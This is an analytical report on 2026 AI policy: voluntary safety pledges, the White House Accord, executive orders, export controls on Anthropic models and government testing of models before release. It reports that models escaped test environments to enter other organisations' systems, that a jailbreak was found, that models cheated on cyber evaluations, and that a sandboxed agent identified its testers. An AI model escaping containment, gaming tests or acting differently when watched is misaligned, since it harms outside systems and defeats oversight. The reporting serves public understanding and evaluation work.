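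The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so it could earn points for something it would have done anyway. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress after one year, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found solid evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. The companies were describing their own work, so it is also hard to tell from the article how much the promises changed.

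The study recommends that future commitments state a specific goal and what would count as proof of reaching it. Governments should also tailor commitments to the companies making them, since it makes little sense to ask a business that trains few models for elaborate protection of model weights. Each company could publish a report after, say, six months on what it had done to meet its commitments and whether they had changed its behaviour. These reports would take little effort and would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

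### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the document's title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier that day, Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures.

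One of the companies wrote the first draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. He discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials then helped shape the text. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 promises but not this accord, although Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the lunch.

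Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, reproduces or paraphrases most of the text, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It describes "four layers of controls and audits" that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
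2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Each layer is meant to catch the failures of the one below it. If engineers miss a problem, the internal team may find it. If managers then ignore that team, the auditor can tell directors who do not run the company day to day. But this depends on the auditor seeing enough to notice the failure, and on the directors being willing to delay a profitable product.

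The pledge on unintended access responded to recent incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the developers wanted the models to hack, but not to attack real targets. Because hacking is expected in such a test, a useful control would have to detect that the model had left the simulation.

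The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. The text's only statement about future rules is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and it gives no date for doing so. The signatories commit to carrying out the four layers whether or not the law requires them.

### The Accord compared with the 2023 promises

The two documents have limited overlap because the 2023 list mostly covers what companies should do for outsiders or to their models, while the Accord describes how a company should supervise itself.

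| 2023 promise | Nearest equivalent in the 2026 Accord |
|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | Monitoring of models, with an outside assessment of the controls; no promise that outsiders will attack the model itself |
| 2. Sharing information with companies and governments | Regular meetings between companies on standards; nothing on warning governments |
| 3. Protecting model weights | None |
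| 4. Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | None; the company chooses its auditor |
| 5. Identifying AI-made content | None |
| 6. Public reporting | None; auditors report to the board committee |
| 7. Research on risks to society | None |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | None |

The Accord is stronger on corporate oversight than the 2023 list, which had no equivalent of the board committee or the internal audit team. The 2023 list also did not specifically address models that break into other people's systems. Monitoring during training is important because developers now use powerful models internally before releasing them.

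But the Accord leaves out most of what would let the public check on a company. None of its four layers requires a company to publish an audit or even show it to the government. The government also kept much of its own work private, and *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models. The Accord did not cancel the 2023 promises, so five of its six signatories remain publicly committed to both. The sixth, Musk's xAI, never signed the 2023 list.

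### Reactions to the Accord

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and he credited Trump's leadership, Basu reported. On this view, developers know their systems best and should be responsible for them, so the government can let developers work out the details.

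Amodei, who has argued for slowing down frontier development, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that discussions were continuing about how to address the technology's "very real risks". Zuckerberg also called the Accord a start, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that the speaker wants legislation. Musk was less respectful, and said the executives had essentially agreed to be "grading each other's homework".

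In AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He considered the audit the Accord's strongest tool but did not think it would stop models from hacking outside systems. He still did not dismiss the Accord, because companies cannot easily ignore a public code when many people are already calling for regulation.

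Barbry's doubt about audits seems justified. An auditor who visits occasionally can find that a company has no reliable way to contain its models, but will probably not be there when a model escapes. The company also hires the auditor and may prefer a lenient one. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but in the United States those who audit listed companies must register with an oversight board and follow its standards. The Accord has no comparable arrangement.

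### Deadlines, auditors and Trump's proposed board

On 4 October, Trump announced a government task force instead of the ten-person board he had spoken of at the signing. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads this "Super Intelligence Force", which answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office.

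Besides supervising the Accord, the task force coordinates federal work on AI and the government's contacts with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It also has to reconcile sharply divided factions in the Cabinet, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The officials named to lead it are all members of the administration, so it is not an independent board that could criticise both the companies and the White House.

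The Accord contained no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.

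The commitment on board committees is worded more softly. Each company "will aim to have" a committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that tried but missed this date could therefore still say it had kept the commitment.

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 promises were. By New Year's Day, reporters can ask each company for the name of its auditor, but they will find it harder to learn whether the audit is any good. Companies have to hire auditors a month before their standards are due, and because those standards are internal, an auditor may end up checking whether a company follows its own rules. All the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

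### How the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still break the law if it misleads its customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the agency has to show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

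When the FTC investigates a company for deception, it usually demands documents and testimony, compares what the company said with what it did, and may then file a complaint. Most companies settle and accept an order that governs their conduct for many years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, but it can seek large penalties if the company later violates the order. Facebook agreed to such an order after the FTC accused it in 2011 of breaking privacy promises, most of which it had made voluntarily. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

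The same reasoning could apply to AI safety, but how well depends on the company's wording. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models when it had hired no one, the FTC would have a simple case about a false statement of fact. A promise "to empower trust and safety teams" would be much harder to use, because a court would first have to decide what it meant. Breaking a promise is also not deceptive in itself, since the company may have sincerely changed its plans, though it could get into trouble if it kept advertising the old promise.

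The FTC would also have to show how a promise made to a president bears on ordinary customers' choices. The 2026 text may help because it states that the four layers will give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", which is close to a claim about a product. A business choosing an AI agent to run on its computers would reasonably care whether anyone had checked that the agent stays out of systems it shouldn't enter.

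The FTC can compel a company to hand over internal records, which neither set of voluntary promises enabled the government to do. The FTC could use such records to test claims that Wang and colleagues had to take from the companies' own publications.

Ferguson chairs the agency that could bring a case over a false safety claim, and he also helps lead the task force that negotiates with the same companies. The companies may take the deadlines more seriously as a result. But an official who has presented the Accord as a success may be reluctant to expose a signatory that ignored it.

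Enforcement may also make companies less willing to make precise promises. A company's lawyers will prefer "we aim to" over "we will" if a precise statement could later become evidence against it. The FTC can punish deception, but it cannot make a company promise anything useful, so a company can avoid penalties for broken promises by not making any.

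## US executive orders, from reporting duties to pre-release review

Voluntary promises leave a government dependent on what companies choose to offer. A US president who wants more can sign an executive order without a vote in Congress, but the order can bind companies only if it rests on existing legal powers. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman, who wanted to avert a strike during the Korean War, could not seize steel mills without authorisation from Congress.

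### Statutes a president can use

No statute plainly lets a president approve AI models before their release, so both Biden and Trump relied on laws Congress had passed for other purposes.

| Source of power | What it allows | Use with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Demanding information from industry for national defence | The reporting duty of 2023 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Restricting dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency | A proposed rule, never completed, on foreigners who train large models on American cloud services |
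| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Requiring a licence to give goods, software or technology to foreigners | The order to Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Laws on federal purchasing | Choosing suppliers and setting conditions for them | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 |

A demand for information under the first of these laws does not require a company to change its product. Export controls can block access to a product, though in principle only for foreigners. Purchasing rules matter only to companies that want to sell to the government or that sell to its contractors.

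### The reporting duty of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 required some companies to report to the government. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means. The government had long used the act to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

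The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping people to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Their developers had to report:

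- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Officials could therefore learn who was able to train a model above the threshold before anyone had planned one.

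The order gave the government no power to stop a release. A developer could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without breaching the reporting duty.

The Commerce Department had started demanding information by late January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and no released model had crossed the main threshold by then. The public cannot judge how useful the reports were, because the Defense Production Act restricts the publication of confidential business information.

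Republican critics argued that Congress had meant the act to secure military supplies and that Biden was using it to supervise a commercial technology indefinitely. His defenders could reply that he had asked only for information, which the act explicitly allows. No court settled the argument before Trump returned to office.

### The revocation and the 2025 Action Plan

Trump had campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which also ended the reporting duty.

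In July 2025 the new administration published America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and promote American AI abroad. The plan encouraged open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also recommended that the government work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but placed no duties on the developers. In December Trump issued an order aimed at state AI laws.

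### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration's approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. He signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* identifies one major difference, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

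The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials.
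3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, although many accounts describe them as the wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's period, but they may also have to allow for the partners' period.

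The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens. The 2023 order covered both dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models behave as people intend, to security against attackers. The new order also leaves developers with somewhat less certainty. A company could use the old threshold to work out before training whether it would have to report a model, but now it has to ask the NSA.

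### The ban on licensing

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI" before the May draft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Section 3(c) of the June order rules out a similar arrangement for AI, stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

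The government gave up less with this clause than it might seem. Just Security, an online journal on national security law, explained that the order cites no statute that could support such a requirement, so any attempt to impose one would soon have failed in court.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order is nevertheless a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's, because a benchmark can measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That is an advantage over counting training operations, but companies may decline to take part under Trump's order, whereas Biden's obliged them to report. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the criteria may be too narrow, that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers, and that federal systems storing sensitive details about many companies' models would attract hackers.

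### Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse

AI can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may find the same flaw without knowing that others have found it. The June order therefore gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm the findings and decide which repairs were most urgent.

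The White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it brings federal agencies together with infrastructure companies and open-source software groups, none of which the White House named. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. At the launch, officials did not say which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A few days earlier, the Congressional Research Service had pointed out that the Treasury did not specifically request money for a clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

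### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different law to force two models off the market. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5, its new public model, or Claude Mythos 5, a more capable one. The requirement covered foreigners in every country, including those in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

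*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what led to the letter. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with dangerous requests. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave access to something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It said that the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

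The letter gave a broader reason. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick was concerned about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia using the models.

Many observers suspected that the June letter was revenge. Anthropic had tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of Claude, and in February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic was still fighting in court. After the letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked" Anthropic out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was not very frightened of the model and was mainly using the law to hurt a company it disliked. Hegseth's remark shows hostility, but he didn't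 sign the letter, and the government may have been right about a flaw in the model even if it disliked Anthropic. Outsiders could not settle the matter without knowing what the jailbreak could do.

The dispute ended in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. He cited "significant progress" in weeks of negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness that Amazon's researchers had found, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company also agreed to security commitments. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

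### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. The requirement applies at once, and the department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters normally concern particular customers, and none before this one had covered every foreigner in the world.

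Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against helping military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. But the second ground is an odd basis for the ban, because the regulation covers only certain countries and the ban also applies to Canadians.

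A more basic problem is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user receives answers, but the weights never leave the company's servers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule fits an engineer who receives a copy of the weights well, but it hardly fits someone who chats with the model.

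Existing practice favoured Anthropic's customers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside export law as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

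The government might argue that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that experts can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version customers run, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. The government might also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This avoids the problem with the weights, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

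Emergency economic powers would have been no safer as a legal basis. The government already uses them to block some cloud services to Russia, but the statute protects the flow of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. Later analyses, which had the text, are more doubtful. The government's case looks reasonable for model weights but weak for ordinary use.

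No court decided the question while the controls were in force. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a judge to block. Such cases are also hard to bring because Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

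### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone that day. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not think this process should become the long-term default but considered it the best way to reach a wider release.

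On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted 12 days.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to show that the government had not singled out Anthropic. The government still treated the two companies quite differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept its partners, while Anthropic received a legal order that took a product away from people already using it.

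### How organisations become trusted partners

The trusted partner programme decides which organisations can use a covered model before everyone else. The G7 has discussed a separate scheme for countries.

Officials have published neither a list of partners nor the criteria for choosing them. In a lawsuit, the government had to produce an index of the documents it was withholding, and this index is the best evidence of how the programme works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists 28 messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared for early access. The names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. It seems that a developer proposes some of its customers and the government approves them or leaves them out.

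The first message is dated 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework was due. The government was therefore clearing partners, and OpenAI was restricting a model, before the rules were finished. The last listed message is dated 17 September, so the practice continued after the due date.

Early access to a new model lets a bank use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals get the same tool. It also gives the bank an advantage over competing banks that aren't on the list.

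### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" on 31 July, just before the deadline. Officials briefed companies privately and described the framework to everyone else only in general terms. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the framework applies to certain models whose developers keep their code private.

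Allen works for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power. On 7 August the group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with some exemptions. It sued on 1 September. The group argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks. New models were already going through the review, and the legal protections that the government considered necessary for Gold Eagle could expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

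The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The records were the framework, the 28 messages and a 24 May draft of the executive order. The government cited this draft as the record of its legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle, but withheld it partly on the grounds that it was confidential legal advice. The public therefore can't read the government's explanation of why the programme is lawful. The documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed contain no court ruling on these refusals.

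### The arguments over secrecy

The government says that publishing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", which is easy to believe for some of the material. Attackers could learn from a published hacking benchmark which weaknesses worry the NSA, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign spies would learn from the lists of trusted partners which organisations hold a powerful new model. The lists also contain the developers' business secrets.

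These reasons apply less well to the basic procedure. The order had already made public who designates a model and how long the government may examine it. The coalition that wrote to Trump on 9 September wanted the framework itself, which could be published without the test questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so developers know whether to expect a review. A developer could then plan a release without learning how to cheat. The government's refusal to release even part of the seven pages is hard to defend unless almost every paragraph contains something sensitive.

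Secrecy also affects companies unequally. The largest developers talk to officials regularly and can afford staff with security clearances. A smaller company may not know whether its next model will be covered or whom to ask. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the arrangement strengthens intelligence agencies and a few powerful companies while leaving everyone else uninformed. It adds that foreign businesses will hesitate to depend on American models that can suddenly become unavailable.

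A review before release would matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can admit 20 partners first and the public later, and can shut the model down if something goes wrong. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can collect all the copies. Yet the framework appears to leave open models out. A court declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) cites Mark MacCarthy's argument that the review should include them. Open developers may welcome the exemption, but they cannot read its terms or know how long it will last. A compulsory review would also be hard to impose. According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, recent Supreme Court decisions have left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

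### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls these arrangements a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of his 13 October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He had already made this case at length in work for the center. He argues that no single step creates a licensing system but that together they do, because the government now sets the standards, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model. Some conservatives agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, describes the June order as an involuntary approval system presented as a voluntary one.

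The Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence broadly, as an agency permit, approval or "other form of permission". Licensing in this sense needs a law that forbids an activity without permission, an official who decides whether to give it, and a penalty for anyone who goes ahead without it. A fair system also has published standards and a way to appeal.

| Element | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12–30 June) | GPT-5.6 (26 June–8 July) | Framework (since August) |
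|---|---|---|---|
| Permission required by law | Yes, for access by foreigners, on a disputed legal basis | No, OpenAI agreed to a request | No, the order rules it out |
| Official decision | Yes, by the Commerce Department | Yes, if Axios's "green light" is accurate | The NSA decides which models are covered; the order gives nobody a power to approve release |
| Penalty for going ahead | Yes, under export law | None announced, but Anthropic's case was two weeks old | None in the order |
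| Published standards | No | No | No |
| Appeal | Only a difficult court case | None announced | None in the order |

Anthropic was under a literal licence requirement for 18 days. Wilfully violating export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, far more than the penalty behind Biden's reporting duty. But the requirement applied to two models that one company had already released, so it worked more like a product recall than a system of approval before sale. Transformer aptly called it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

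The GPT-5.6 case is closer to what Conner describes, because the government intervened before the public release and OpenAI waited for its consent. Whether that was licensing depends on whether OpenAI could have refused. No statute prevented it from refusing, and a company that hopes for government contracts has its own reasons to cooperate. But if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had just turned down a government request and lost both its newest models within hours. OpenAI's lawyers would almost certainly have considered that, and it would have made a request from the same government hard to distinguish from an order.

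Conner's description of the result as a system is less well supported. Axios' *AI+ Government* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which better fits the events of June, both of which took place before the framework existed. The messages about trusted partners show that officials still helped choose early users in September, but not that a developer had to wait for permission to release a model to the public, or what would have happened to one that refused to take part.

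The government controlled the release of leading models in June and July 2026, and it still has the means to do so again. The order was voluntary on paper, but companies had less choice in practice that summer. The evidence does not establish a permanent licensing regime, though secrecy makes Conner's claim hard to prove and hard for the administration to refute.

The arrangement leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. He also asked for protection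 against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which only Congress can make binding on a president.

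## Government testing of models before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the body now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already been examining unreleased models for about two years when President Trump's order of June 2026 offered developers a government review. Both employ specialists who can check a developer's claims about a model by running it themselves.

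### How a test works

Neither Britain nor the United States has a law that obliges developers to submit models to these institutes. A test therefore begins with an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding. This sets out what the two sides intend to do, and normally neither could enforce it in court. A typical test then has four steps:

1. The developer gives the testers a nearly finished version of the model some days or weeks before launch. They usually reach it through an API, a connection that carries their questions to the company's servers and brings back the answers, so the weights never leave the company. The developer may switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what it can do.
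2. The testers look for abilities that could threaten national security. The first technical results from AISI, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, the models' ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards.
3. The testers send their findings to the developer in private. The institute may publish a summary later, or the company may include one in its system card, the document in which it describes a new model's abilities and risks.
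4. The developer decides whether to release the model.

The institutes' private findings can improve a product even though the institutes cannot order developers to change it. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers could exploit them to take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

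Testers outside government work under similar terms. Anthropic gave METR, an American non-profit, API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and let it see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary of the test before METR approved the final version.

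### Limits of the evidence

Testers who work through an API have no access to the model's weights, so they cannot retrain it to check for abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out, or search its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. They seldom see the training data either. The developer may go on adjusting the model after they finish, so the public may get a slightly different version than the one tested.

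Time and computing power also affect test results. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's compute during a test changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast frontier models seem to be improving. A short test with little compute tends to make a model look weaker than it is.

Models can also distort a test. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that finds a shortcut may get credit for a skill it didn't use, so testers have to read the record of what it did as well as count its successes. In April AISI had placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. A model that can tell who is testing it might behave differently.

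An attack on a model may fail only because the testers had too little access or time, so an institute can warn that a model is unsafe much more firmly than it can reassure people that it is safe. AISI said in November 2026 that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

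### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, and it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, around the time of the Bletchley summit. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. Access was uneven at first, and Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not let the institute test their models before launch.

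In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had already been testing for these dangers, so the renaming changed its public image more than its work.

AISI reports that it was continuing its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and began working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said it had more than 100 specialists.

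### The American institute

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency within the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the institute agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. On 29 August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

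The two institutes soon published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. In the December 2024 test of o1, the American team used 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

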